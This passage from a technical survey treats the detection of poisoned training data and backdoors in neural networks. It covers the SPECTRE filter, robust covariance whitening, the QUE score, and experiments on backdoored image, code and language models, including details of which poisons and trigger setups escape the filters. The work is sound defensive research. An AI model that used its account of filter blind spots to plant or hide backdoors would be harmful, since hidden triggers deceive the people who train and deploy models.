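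The projection also discards any separation outside the top k components. Suppose the poisons have the same covariance as the clean data but are shifted six clean standard deviations along one of its principal axes. They multiply the group's variance on that axis by 1 + 36ε(1−ε), where ε is the poisoned fraction of the group. Adding 500 poisons to 5,000 clean deer gives a factor of 4.0, which can move the axis far up the variance ranking. Adding 31 gives a factor of only 1.2, so a low-variance axis stays near the bottom and is included only if k is large.

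A large k has its own cost. According to Hayase and colleagues, the clean features are less well behaved in the lower components, where they can have heavy tails, and the covariance estimate then fails. They illustrate both problems with a pair of attacks:

- In one, the attacker adds 500 pictures of deer that an image-generating network has distorted. SPECTRE removes nearly all of them if k is at most 55, but k = 60 can fail completely.
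- In the other, the attacker adds 31 trucks with a two-way pixel trigger. Here k has to be at least 85.

No fixed k works for both. The second attack is a weak example, though, because 31 such trucks gave an attack success rate of only 0.2% with no defence, so missing them would do no harm. The stronger evidence is a comparison over a range of attacks, in which the researchers measured the share of poisons that SPECTRE removed:

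| Choice of k | Average share removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best k for each attack, chosen with knowledge of the poisons | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Automatic rule | 98.2% | 87.1% |

The worst cases in the last two rows match the rates for removing 28 and 27 of 31 poisons, so they may differ by a single image.

### How SPECTRE chooses k

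A user doesn't know which examples are poisoned and so can't compute the share removed. The automatic rule replaces it with a quantity that the user can compute, the mean QUE score. This is an average of the variances of the whitened data that gives most weight to the largest ones. For each k up to a chosen maximum, the rule does the following:

1. Project the group onto its top k principal components and run SPECTRE.
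2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the examples that remain.
3. Whiten all the examples with it, including the removed ones.
4. Compute the mean QUE score of the whitened examples.

The rule then picks the k with the highest mean score. If SPECTRE has removed the poisoned examples, the covariance in step 2 is estimated from clean data, and the poisoned examples stand out when they return in step 3. If it has missed them, they inflate that covariance and stand out less.

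For poisons six standard deviations out at ε = 0.05, the variance along the separation is 2.71 after successful removal and 1 in every other direction. With SPECTRE's weighting, the mean score for k = 50 is then about 1.9, but it stays near 1 if the filter misses the poisons. Adding 50 directions without signal lowers the 1.9 to 1.6, so the rule tends to select the smallest k that captures the separation. In Hayase and colleagues' plots for the two attacks above, the mean score is highest at values of k where SPECTRE removes most of the poisons.

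The score rises whenever SPECTRE removes a compact group that differs from the rest, so removing a rare but genuine kind of deer picture could raise it just as removing a cluster of trucks would. The rule also requires the poison rate as an input and has to run the whole filter once for every k.

Hayase and colleagues tried two refinements of the projection. The first used robust principal components, which limit the poisons' influence on the choice of directions. The second computed the directions from one half of the data and projected the other half, which prevents overfitting. Neither improved the results.

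### Classes with 500 examples or fewer

Hayase and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, so their results don't show how the rule behaves on smaller classes. A covariance estimate from 500 clean examples is only as accurate in 5 dimensions as one from 5,000 is in 50. With 500 clean examples and k = 50, sampling error alone can make a variance estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

Small samples also inflate the distances of clean examples that the filter has removed by mistake, which makes their removal look somewhat justified. With 500 examples and k = 100, a clean example left out of the covariance estimate has an average squared distance of about 125, compared with 100 for those kept in. With 5,000 examples, the average for a clean example left out is 102.

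The poison rate may also be higher in a small class. If an attack needs 125 poisoned images regardless of class size, they make up 2.4% of a class with 5,000 clean examples but 20% of a class with 500. At 20%, random pairing would put at least one poisoned image in 36% of the pairs. A user who has to filter a class that small would do better to keep k very low, and accept that the filter will miss poisons in narrow directions.

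### Borrowing information from elsewhere

One remedy is to pool the classes by subtracting each class's own mean and computing a single covariance from all the examples. For CIFAR-10, this gives 50,500 examples, of which 500 poisoned trucks make up only 1%. Ignoring constants, ε²d² + d is about 5,700 even with all 4,096 features.

Pooling assumes that every class has the same covariance. Suppose the deer have variances of 100 and 1 on two axes, while the other nine classes have variances of 1 and 100. The pooled variance on the deer's narrow axis is about 90, so poisons 6 units from the deer mean along that axis appear only 0.6 standard deviations away. Real classes are unlikely to differ this much, but a user should compare their covariances before pooling them.

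Shrinkage instead mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix, usually the identity multiplied by the average variance. This stabilizes the smallest estimated variances, which have the largest relative errors. But it assumes that the true variances are fairly similar, and when they aren't, it distorts the estimate most in the low-variance directions, where poisons tend to lie. In the two-feature case with variances of 100 and 1, giving the identity term a weight of 10% raises the smaller variance to 5.95. A poison six standard deviations from the mean in that direction then appears to be only about 2.5 away.

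A user might also know something about the covariance's structure, for example that most entries are close to zero. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, work out how much such knowledge helps when the clean data are Gaussian. The sampling error then depends on how many distinguishable matrices the assumed structure allows near the true one, instead of on all d² entries. The structure does not remove the error from the poisons, which is between ε and ε log(1/ε) in Frobenius norm.

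Their estimator runs a tournament over an ever finer net of candidate matrices, which works for proving a bound but is not practical. The proof also requires a poison rate of at most 1/32, or 1/64 if the mean is unknown and the user has to pair the examples. All three truck attacks in the table above have poison rates above 1/64.

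## Checking whether network features suit the estimators

More images of deer would not help if their features had the wrong distribution. The theorems behind the filters make five assumptions about clean features:

1. Their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The mean filter needs this to get an error below √ε.
2. Their fourth moments are those of a Gaussian with the same covariance. SPECTRE's covariance filter needs this to recognise excess variation.
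3. They form a single cluster.
4. A few directions don't hold most of the variance. The Gaussian covariance filter can do without this, because whitening removes differences in scale, but Novikov's elliptical estimator can't.
5. They are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Features from a trained network satisfy none of these exactly, so the user has to find out which violations are large enough to matter.

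### Rectified features

Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting features can't be Gaussian, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The departure is usually measured by excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a standardised feature, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and 2.4 for a standard Gaussian that has passed through a ReLU.

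SPECTRE's covariance filter subtracts examples in pairs, which halves the excess kurtosis. After whitening, the squared differences for this feature have a variance of 3.2. This exceeds the rough stopping threshold of 2.9 worked out earlier for ε = 0.05, so the filter would start deleting clean images.

Units that rarely respond are much worse. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for the 2% of deer with large antlers and 0 for the rest. Those deer are seven standard deviations from the mean, further out than the poisons in the earlier examples, and the output's excess kurtosis is 45.

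Principal components reduce the problem because they mix many units. Adding 100 independent units with equal weights divides the excess kurtosis by 100. But a low-variance component may depend on only a few units and would then benefit less. That may be why Hayase and colleagues found heavy tails in the lower components.

### Resilience

The proof for the mean filter used resilience, the property that deleting up to a fraction ε of the clean points moves their mean by at most σ. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) proposed this as a condition on the clean data without assuming a particular distribution. The condition limits the tails, since the fraction ε of points farthest out in any direction must average at most σ(1−ε)/ε from the mean along that direction, which is 19σ at ε = 0.05.

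The table compares several features, each rescaled to variance 1. The last column shows how far deleting the top 5% of the values shifts the mean.

| Clean feature | Excess kurtosis | Average of the top 5% | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 2.06 | 0.11 |
| Laplace | 3 | 2.33 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian after a ReLU | 2.4 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| On for 2% of images, otherwise off | 45 | 2.71 | 0.14 |
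| Worst case for variance 1 | 15 | 4.36 | 0.23 |

The kurtosis varies enormously, but the resilience barely changes. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that an estimator with unlimited computing time can recover the mean to within 2σ, where the resilience σ is the furthest the mean of the clean points can move when a share ε/(1−ε) of them is deleted. At ε = 0.05, the error is therefore at most 0.47 for any clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction.

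Resilience also requires fewer examples than accurate estimates of fourth moments, which take about d². Steinhardt and colleagues proved that about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² examples are enough when the clean distribution has bounded moments, and they believe the true dependence on d is close to d log d.

Another advantage is that resilience is a property of the 5,000 vectors the user has. A proof that assumes resilience doesn't depend on how the vectors were produced, so it still applies if a network learned them from the same images. In practice, the efficient filters rely on bounded variance, which implies resilience.

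Whitening needs the same property for the covariance, so deleting a few images must barely change the variance in any direction. This is a stronger requirement because the points furthest from the mean contribute much of the variance. The furthest 5% account for 28% of the variance in a Gaussian sample and 42% in a Laplace distribution. For the antler unit, deleting the 2% of deer that have antlers removes all the variance. If a filter has deleted 75 of the 100 antlered deer, the other 25 are 14 standard deviations from the new mean, so they look even more suspicious than before. Hayase and colleagues write that the "resilience property fails" in the lower components.

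Assuming sub-Gaussian tails is weaker than assuming exact Gaussian moments but stronger than assuming resilience. It limits how fast the moments grow along each direction. Checking this limit for every direction at once is generally infeasible. The moments are "certifiable" if the bound minus the moment can be written as a sum of squared polynomials, because a convex program can then find a proof that the bound holds. According to Novikov, efficient covariance estimators with dimension-independent errors previously existed only for distributions with such certificates. These estimators don't need the exact Gaussian fourth moments, but the convex programs are large, and clean features with heavy tails would still fail the condition.

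### How far real features are from Gaussian

Most of the measurements come from research on detecting unfamiliar or misclassified images, which uses the same means, covariances and Mahalanobis distances. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied the low-variance directions that matter to a poison filter. They took six networks trained for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removed the top 512 principal components and measured what remained in each class.

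| Network | Dimensions left | Median excess kurtosis | Classes with more than one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 256 | 0.12 | 10.8% |
| DINOv2 | 256 | 0.24 | 24.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,536 | 1.04 | 5.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 512 | 1.09 | 24.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1,280 | 1.10 | 8.1% |
| Swin-B | 512 | 2.07 | 22.0% |

If a direction that SPECTRE uses had the same kurtosis, the variance of its whitened squares would be about 2.1 for ViT-B/16, 2.5 for ResNet-50 and 3.0 for Swin-B. Only the Swin-B value is above the threshold of 2.9. These are medians, so the typical class might pass on most of these networks, but the worst classes are further from Gaussian.

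Shin and Kim also compared a separate covariance for each class with one shared by all classes. The separate covariances predicted the networks' errors better on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 and worse on the other four. Shin and Kim blame heavy tails for the worse results, but the two networks where separate covariances did better also have the fewest dimensions left. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so a class covariance estimated in 1,536 dimensions would be unreliable even if the data were Gaussian.

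In high dimension, the feature vectors of a Gaussian class with a well-spread covariance have nearly equal lengths. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of network feature vectors vary far more than this. In SwinV2-B the lengths had heavy tails, and in both SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B the features had heavy tails along individual directions. The features of a ViT trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation were close to Gaussian. This difference affected how well detectors rejected unfamiliar images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the SwinV2-B detector also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones and the ViT detector accepted 31.3%, even though SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

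To fix this, they divide each vector by its length before estimating anything, which improved detection consistently across 44 models. Novikov's estimator rescales paired differences for the same reason. Neither work tested the change on poisoned data. After dividing by length, a user can no longer use length to help identify poisoned vectors, but Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of poisoned and clean vectors overlap substantially.

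Müller and Hein also measured how much each class's variance differs from the pooled variance, which matters when pooling the classes to get a larger sample. The squared relative difference, averaged over all directions, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT, so a class's variance typically differed from the pooled value by about 50% and 22%, respectively. Scaling the vectors to unit length reduced the SwinV2-B average to 0.12.

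*GHOST* (2025) reports more favorable results. It ran 1.28 million normality tests on the features of one large network, one for each pair of class and feature, and only 2.79% rejected normality. The rejection rate was 0.56% for Swin-T and 8.27% for DenseNet-121, the only ReLU network among the four tested. *GHOST* treats a rate near 3% as what chance would produce, but the tests used a correction designed to keep false rejections very rare, so nearly all of the roughly 36,000 rejections must be real departures from normality. The same correction lets milder departures go undetected. The tests also covered only single features, which can look Gaussian even when their combinations don't.

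### Classes with several subtypes

*GHOST* gives the example of ImageNet's "baseball" class, which contains both pictures of balls and pictures of games. If two such subtypes have the same covariance and the smaller one makes up less than about 21% of the class, the gap between their means raises the kurtosis, just as a group of poisons does. The filter may then delete the smaller subtype.

A larger subtype lowers the kurtosis, so the covariance filter doesn't remove it, but the gap between the subtype and the rest of the class still inflates the variance. If the deer fall into two equal groups whose centres are 6 standard deviations apart, measured within each group, the variance along the line between the centres is 10 instead of 1. Poisons 6 of those standard deviations from the middle then appear to be only 1.9 away.

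### The embedding experiments of Anderson and Phillips

Anderson and Phillips tested mean estimators on real embeddings, which are vectors that a trained model assigns to words or images. They generated 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means a branch of study, then extracted the vector for "field" from four language models whose vectors have 384 to 768 dimensions.

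They first used only the "land" sentences. They estimated the mean from the vectors of all but one sentence and measured its distance from the vector left out. No method clearly beat the ordinary mean, and the eigenvalue filter was significantly worse on all four models. They then replaced up to 45% of the "land" vectors with "study" vectors. The entropy filter's estimate was almost as close to the true "land" mean as the average of the remaining "land" vectors was, but the eigenvalue filter failed badly.

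Anderson and Phillips got similar results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats contaminated with images of dogs, using 2,048 features from a ResNet-50. With 10% contamination, only the entropy filter and the median of means clearly beat the ordinary mean, even when there were many more images than features. In a smaller test on 100 pleasant and unpleasant words, the entropy filter again beat the ordinary mean.

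The eigenvalue filter may have failed because a few directions dominate the variance, which would violate the fourth assumption. Heavy tails are probably not the main reason, since the best filters did about as well on synthetic data with Laplace or Poisson features as on Gaussian data. Anderson and Phillips rescaled all the features by a single number, which makes only the average variance 1. With d features, the largest variance is then d divided by the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance. For 400 vectors of 768 features, their threshold is 8.3, so even clean data pass only if the effective rank is above about 92. If it is lower, the filter keeps deleting ordinary examples along the direction in which clean data vary most.

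The entropy filter succeeded only when Anderson and Phillips made it stop after deleting twice the expected share of corrupted examples, and it did much worse without this limit. Its ranking of the examples was evidently useful even though its stopping rule was wrong. This is encouraging for SPECTRE, which also deletes a fixed number of examples at the end, although its covariance filter still relies on a threshold. Anderson and Phillips didn't test whitening with a full robust covariance, and their contamination was a natural second group, whereas an attacker might choose examples that are harder to filter out.

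### Features learned from the poisoned data

The fifth assumption fails because the feature vectors come from a network trained on the same images. Replacing one image would change the trained network and therefore all 5,500 vectors. So error bounds for independent samples don't strictly apply, and nobody knows how inaccurate they are here.

Hayase and colleagues tried splitting the data when choosing the principal components, without any gain, but that doesn't make the features independent. A fuller remedy would be to train one network on each half of the images and use it to compute the vectors of the other half, so that every vector comes from an image its network wasn't trained on. But each network would then be trained on only half the poisons. With 500 poisoned trucks, each would get about 250, enough for a strong backdoor. With 125, each would get about 62, and might not learn the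 trigger well enough to separate the trucks from the deer.

Long training creates a different difficulty, called neural collapse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training draws the last-layer features of each class towards the class mean. A common measure is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{between}}},$$

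where C is the number of classes, Σ_c is the covariance within class c and Σ_between is the covariance of the class means. It falls towards zero as the features collapse.

Collapse doesn't necessarily hurt a filter that whitens, because ρ stays the same if Δ and the spread of the deer both shrink by a factor of ten. But it can hurt the filter if the network, which is trained to label the trucks "deer", moves them toward the deer mean faster than the deer contract.

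Granziol's *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) plots last-layer features on CIFAR-10 and shows that the trigger moved images from all nine other classes into a compact region near the target class. The plot doesn't give the remaining distance to the target class in clean standard deviations, which a filter needs. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) is somewhat reassuring because it found that backdoors weaken collapse and that clean models collapse at least as much as poisoned ones.

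*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studies a backdoor in a small language model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. A spectral detector's AUC was 0.992 when training had partly converged and 0.587 at full collapse, when the top direction had come to line up with the difference between the clean classes. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples still separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly, so the features still distinguished the two groups, but not along the direction the detector used. Parekh's attacker controlled the whole training process, unlike the truck attacker. The detector also didn't whiten the features, so SPECTRE, which does, might have lost less.

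These results suggest taking the features from an earlier checkpoint or an earlier layer, as long as the network has learned the trigger by that point. Another option is to train with sharpness-aware minimisation, which optimises for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) found that this method left poisoned features further from the clean centre than ordinary training did. A later section discusses whether a working backdoor must leave any separation at all.

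### Four checks

**Whitened distances.** If the clean features are Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distances in k dimensions follow a chi-squared distribution with mean k and standard deviation √(2k). The user can sort the distances and plot them against the values this distribution predicts. With k = 50, only about five of 5,000 clean deer should have a squared distance above 87. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) includes such a plot for eight learned features, and most points follow the predicted line but the extreme tail doesn't. Poisons also affect the tail, so the middle of the plot is a better guide to the clean features. For example, if 500 trucks are centred 6 standard deviations out, nearly half will be above 87.

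**Kurtosis by direction.** A distance computed over 50 directions can hide a problem in one of them, so the user should also compute the excess kurtosis along each component. Its standard error is 0.07 for 5,000 Gaussian examples and 0.22 for 500. The size of the departure from normality matters more than its statistical significance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), the Shapiro–Wilk test rejected normality for all ten digit classes with 5,000 values each, even though its statistic was between 0.983 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) warns similarly about Mardia's test, which uses third and fourth moments, and recommends plots instead. With the filter's constant set to 1 and ε = 0.05, an excess kurtosis up to about 1.8 is tolerable, while poisons 6 standard deviations from the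 mean produce an excess kurtosis of about 6.

The user splits the group at random, estimates a robust covariance from each half, and whitens one estimate with the other. The resulting variances should all be near 1. With 5,500 examples and SPECTRE's pairing, sampling error alone spreads them from about 0.7 to 1.4 at k = 20 and from 0.6 to 1.7 at k = 50. A value of 5 means that a few images dominate some direction, or that the filter deleted a subtype from one half and kept it in the other. Agreement between the halves is weaker evidence, because both contain the same kinds of poison and their estimates can be wrong in the same way.

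**Other classes.** The user can run the first three checks on every class. If the attacker has one target, the other nine CIFAR-10 classes show what clean features from this network look like. A fault that appears in most classes probably comes from the network, while a fault in only one could be poison or a subtype, since up to a quarter of the classes in Shin and Kim's measurements had more than one peak. Looking at the images that lie furthest out will often show which it is, at least when the poisons are as obvious as trucks labelled "deer".

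| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis rises in the lower components of most classes | Heavy tails in low-variance directions | Reduce k to stop before the rise |
| Too many small and too many large distances in most classes | Vector lengths that vary too much | Scale every vector to unit length |
| High kurtosis in one direction of one class | Poisons or a rare subtype | Look at the images before deleting them |
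| Two large groups in one class | Common subtypes | Filter each group separately, after checking that neither consists of poisons |
| The two halves disagree | A few influential images, or too few examples | Reduce k and limit how many examples the covariance filter may delete |
| NC1 falls sharply late in training | Neural collapse | Use an earlier checkpoint or layer |

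## Scoring each example after whitening

After whitening, each image in the "deer" group still has k coordinates, and the filter has to turn them into one number to decide which images to delete. Here yᵢ is the whitened vector of example i, and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, including the poisons. If the group contained only clean images, every eigenvalue of Σ̃ would be roughly 1, so an eigenvalue well above 1 suggests poisons or an error in the whitening.

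### Squared length and the top eigenvector

The two simplest scores are the squared length ‖yᵢ‖² and the squared projection (vᵀyᵢ)² onto the top eigenvector v of Σ̃. Which one works depends on how many directions the poisoned examples occupy.

Suppose an attacker divides the poisons equally among m perpendicular directions and raises the variance by c in each. Each direction then holds a fraction ε/m of the examples, so the poisons must lie √(cm/ε) from the centre. Take ε = 0.05, c = 1.5 and k = 100. With one direction, each poison's squared length increases by 30, only 2.1 standard deviations of a clean example's squared length. With ten directions, it increases by 300, or 21 standard deviations. By contrast, the top eigenvector exposes the poisons when they share one direction but can miss most of them when they are divided among ten.

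### Deriving the QUE score

The quantum entropy (QUE) score of Dong and colleagues is a compromise between the two. It starts from the observation that every direction with excess variance is evidence of outliers, so a good score should use as many of them as possible. To do this it spreads a total weight of 1 over perpendicular directions. A matrix U records the choice: its eigenvectors are the directions, and its eigenvalues p₁, …, p_k are their weights. The best U maximises

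$$\alpha\,\operatorname{tr}(U\tilde\Sigma) + S(U), \qquad S(U) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

over all U with nonnegative eigenvalues that sum to 1. The first term is α times the average variance along the chosen directions, so it favours the largest. The entropy S(U) is greatest when all the weights are equal. (Physicists use the same entropy for quantum states, hence the name.)

The entropy depends only on the weights, and for given weights the first term is largest when U has the same eigenvectors as Σ̃. That leaves the weights to find. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th eigenvector, they must maximise the sum of pⱼ(αλⱼ − log pⱼ). Setting the derivative with respect to each pⱼ equal to a common constant, which keeps the total at 1, gives

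$$p_j = \frac{e^{\alpha\lambda_j}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha\lambda_l}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad U = \frac{\exp(\alpha\tilde\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}\exp(\alpha\tilde\Sigma)}.$$

The matrix exponential exp(M) keeps the eigenvectors of M and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^λ. It equals the series I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, so a program can approximate it without computing eigenvectors.

The QUE score of an example is yᵀUy, the weighted average of its squared coordinates along the eigenvectors. At α = 0 every weight is 1/k, so the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows, the weight shifts to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and in the limit the score is the squared projection onto that eigenvector.

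### How SPECTRE scales the score

The effect of α depends on the size of the variances, so in their outlier experiments Dong and colleagues divide the covariance by its largest eigenvalue, ‖Σ̃‖, before taking the exponential. Hayase and colleagues changed this for SPECTRE to

$$\tau_i = \frac{y_i^{\top}Q\,y_i}{\operatorname{tr}Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right).$$

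The new denominator changes the scores, but subtracting I in the numerator does not, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. In SPECTRE, the top direction always gets e^α times the weight of a direction with variance 1, which is 55 times at α = 4. In the earlier version, that ratio shrinks when the signature is weak. If the largest variance is 1.5, it is only 3.8 at the same α.

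SPECTRE's version is therefore better at detecting weak signatures, but it also amplifies sampling noise. With 5,000 clean examples and k = 50, sampling error alone can produce a largest variance of about 1.2, and that direction would also get 55 times the normal weight. If the robust covariance is so inflated that every whitened variance is below 1, the denominator becomes negative and the direction with the smallest variance gets the most weight.

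### An example with 100 dimensions

Suppose the whitened data have 100 dimensions, and two groups of poisoned examples have raised the variance to 4 in one direction and 3.5 in another. The other 98 variances are 1. One poisoned example from the second group lies 6 standard deviations of the clean data from the mean along the second direction and is ordinary in every other direction.

The poisoned example's projection on the top eigenvector is similar to that of a clean deer example, so scoring by that projection doesn't detect it. Its squared length is about 135, or 2.5 standard deviations above the clean average of 100, and roughly 1% of clean examples score at least as high.

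With SPECTRE's formula and α = 4, the three kinds of direction get weights proportional to 54.6, 28.0 and 1. The poison's score is then about 11 standard deviations above the clean average. QUE scores have a longer tail than a Gaussian, so this is less extreme than 11 standard deviations would be for a Gaussian score. Still, if 5,000 deer images had Gaussian representations, we would expect fewer than one to score that high.

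The table repeats the calculation for other values of α and for a poison 6 standard deviations out along the first direction. The last two columns give the distance above the clean average, in standard deviations of the clean scores.

| α | Weight on first direction | Weight on second direction | Poison along first | Poison along second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared length) | 1% | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
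| 2 | 7% | 5% | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 30% | 16% | 21.7 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 77% | 20% | 23.9 | 6.3 |
| ∞ (top eigenvector) | 100% | 0% | 24.7 | 0 |

Moving from α = 4 to the top eigenvector barely improves the score of the first group, and it loses the second group entirely.

### Why the same weights speed up mean estimation

Dong and colleagues developed the score to speed up the iterative mean filter, which can need about d rounds when an attacker spreads outliers over d axes. In the University of Washington's example, squared length would be enough to catch all the outliers at once, because they are far longer than clean examples. But squared length fails if the attacker puts every outlier at a single point 10/√ε from the centre. At ε = 0.05 and d = 4,096, that point is 45 from the centre, closer than a typical clean example, which is 64 away.

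The faster filter uses matrix multiplicative weights, a method from the theory of repeated games. It works in epochs. Let λ₀ be the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance when an epoch begins. Each round then has three steps:

1. Add up the weighted covariances from all the rounds of the epoch so far, divide by λ₀, take the matrix exponential and scale it so that its eigenvalues sum to 1. Call the result U.
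2. Score every example with U.
3. If the weighted total of the scores exceeds λ₀/3, reduce the weights of high-scoring examples until the total is at most a third of what it was. Otherwise leave the weights alone.

The epoch ends when the top eigenvalue has fallen to three quarters of λ₀.

To see why this takes few rounds, imagine a player who bets on directions. In each round the player spreads a bet according to U and wins the variance that remains along those directions after step 3. Multiplicative weights guarantee that the player's total winnings can't be far below what the best single direction would have earned. But the filter has just reduced the variance along the player's directions, so the player wins at most λ₀/3 per round. No direction can then have kept a high variance throughout. In symbols, if Mₜ is the covariance after round t and the epoch lasts T rounds,

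$$T\,\|M_T\| \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_t M_t\Big\| \;\le\; 2\sum_t \operatorname{tr}(U_tM_t) + \lambda_0\log d \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}T\lambda_0 + \lambda_0\log d .$$

The first inequality holds because reweighting never increases the variance in any direction. Dividing by T shows that 12 log d rounds are enough to reduce the top eigenvalue to ¾λ₀. The algorithm needs about log d epochs, for a total of order log² d rounds.

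Each round takes time roughly proportional to nd, the size of the data. The program avoids building U by replacing the exponential with a polynomial and using a random projection to estimate the scores to within about 10%, which is accurate enough for the proof. The whole algorithm therefore runs in time nd up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods took about nd² or nd/ε⁶, where 1/ε⁶ is 64 million at ε = 0.05.

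The constants limit the speedup. For d = 4,096, 12 log d is about 100 rounds per epoch, and reducing the top eigenvalue a thousandfold takes 24 epochs, or 2,400 rounds, which is not much better than the plain filter's worst case of 4,096. SPECTRE has little need for the speed because it works in at most about 100 dimensions, where the exact exponential is easy to compute. It uses the score without the repeated rounds. The method also doesn't help SPECTRE's covariance step, because Dong and colleagues left the extension to covariance estimation as an open problem.

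Later work reused or replaced the method. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) applies it to a general problem of reweighting samples. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) describes a simpler alternative that tracks a single measure of progress and is easier to combine with clustering. *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) raises the covariance to the power log d instead of taking its exponential, which has a similar effect. If the logarithm is base 2, a direction with half the top variance gets 1/d of the top direction's weight.

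### Tests on data with known outliers

Dong and colleagues compared scores on three kinds of data, each with outliers of m different types:

- **Synthetic points.** The clean points are Gaussian in 128 dimensions. The outliers form tight clusters on both sides of the centre along m axes, at a distance proportional to √(m/ε).
- **Word embeddings.** The clean examples are 100-dimensional vectors for the words in a passage of about 1,000 words from Sherlock Holmes. The outliers are vectors for words from the opening paragraphs of m Wikipedia articles.
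- **CIFAR-10 images.** The data are the red channels of about 4,500 ordinary images and 500 altered ones. The altered images form m groups, and each group has one pixel set to a fixed value.

Over a wide range of α, QUE had a higher AUC (where 0.5 is chance) than both squared length and the top eigenvector on all three kinds of data, by at least one standard deviation across 20 trials. As the number of outlier directions in the synthetic points grew, QUE's lead over the top eigenvector grew and the best α fell. The researchers recommend α = 4 as a rule of thumb.

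These tests gave the scores an advantage they would lack when filtering poisoned data. The synthetic points needed no whitening. For the other tests, the researchers computed the whitening from separate clean data (another passage of Sherlock Holmes and about 5,000 fresh CIFAR-10 images). The image test also used raw pixels, so it is weak evidence of how well the scores work on the features of a backdoored network.

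On a benchmark called InternetAds, which the researchers didn't whiten, QUE did worse than several standard methods:

| Score | AUC on InternetAds |
|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | 0.539 |
| QUE, α = 4 | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| Squared length | 0.723 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.855 |

The outliers in InternetAds are far from their nearest neighbours, so one can identify them individually. In the synthetic data, the outliers are much closer to their neighbours than the clean points are, so a method that looks for isolated points ranks them as the most normal. Poisoned trucks that share a trigger may well be more like the synthetic outliers if the trigger pulls their features together.

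Dong and colleagues also tested a fast approximation of QUE on synthetic data with 8,192 dimensions, where it still beat the two simple scores. On CIFAR-10, they combined it with a whitening method that takes less compute because it rescales only the top 30% of the principal components, and QUE kept some of its advantage. This shortcut is a poor choice for a poison filter because it leaves the low-variance directions unscaled, and the poison signal often lies in those directions.

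### The choice of α on poisoned networks

Hayase and colleagues whitened the features of backdoored networks with the robust covariance, then tested five values of α. The table shows how many poisoned examples remained after they deleted the usual number of examples, 1.5 times the number poisoned.

| Pixel attack | Poisons | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
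| Two-way | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three-way | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top eigenvector fails on the strong one-way attack, whose poisons vary widely in many directions. Squared length does badly on the weak three-way attack, whose 62 poisons vary strongly along only one direction despite the three triggers. Whitening left the clean deer with extra variance in some other directions, and squared length includes that variance too. The number of triggers is therefore a poor guide to the right α, which is a reason to prefer a value that works in both cases.

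Of the entries in the table, only the 118 survivors of the one-way attack, which works with 125 poisons, would clearly have left a working backdoor. With no defence, 62 two-way poisons gave an attack success rate of 1.7% and 125 gave 10.6%, so even the 97 survivors in the second row would probably have done little. The three-way attack had a success rate of 1.0% before filtering. The case against squared length is therefore weaker than it looks from the counts, although other attacks need fewer poisons. The counts are also noisy, because Hayase and colleagues trained only one network per poisoned data set. Their main results list 13 survivors for the two-way attack at α = 4, compared with 30 here.

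### How many directions to use in code models

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) used a cruder solution to the same problem in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. They planted backdoors in models that name a function from its code. The triggers were dead code, which never runs or has no effect. Some attacks inserted the same snippet into every poisoned example, and others generated a different one for each. The top eigenvector alone didn't work well, so they scored each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten eigenvectors, which caught almost all the poisoned examples.

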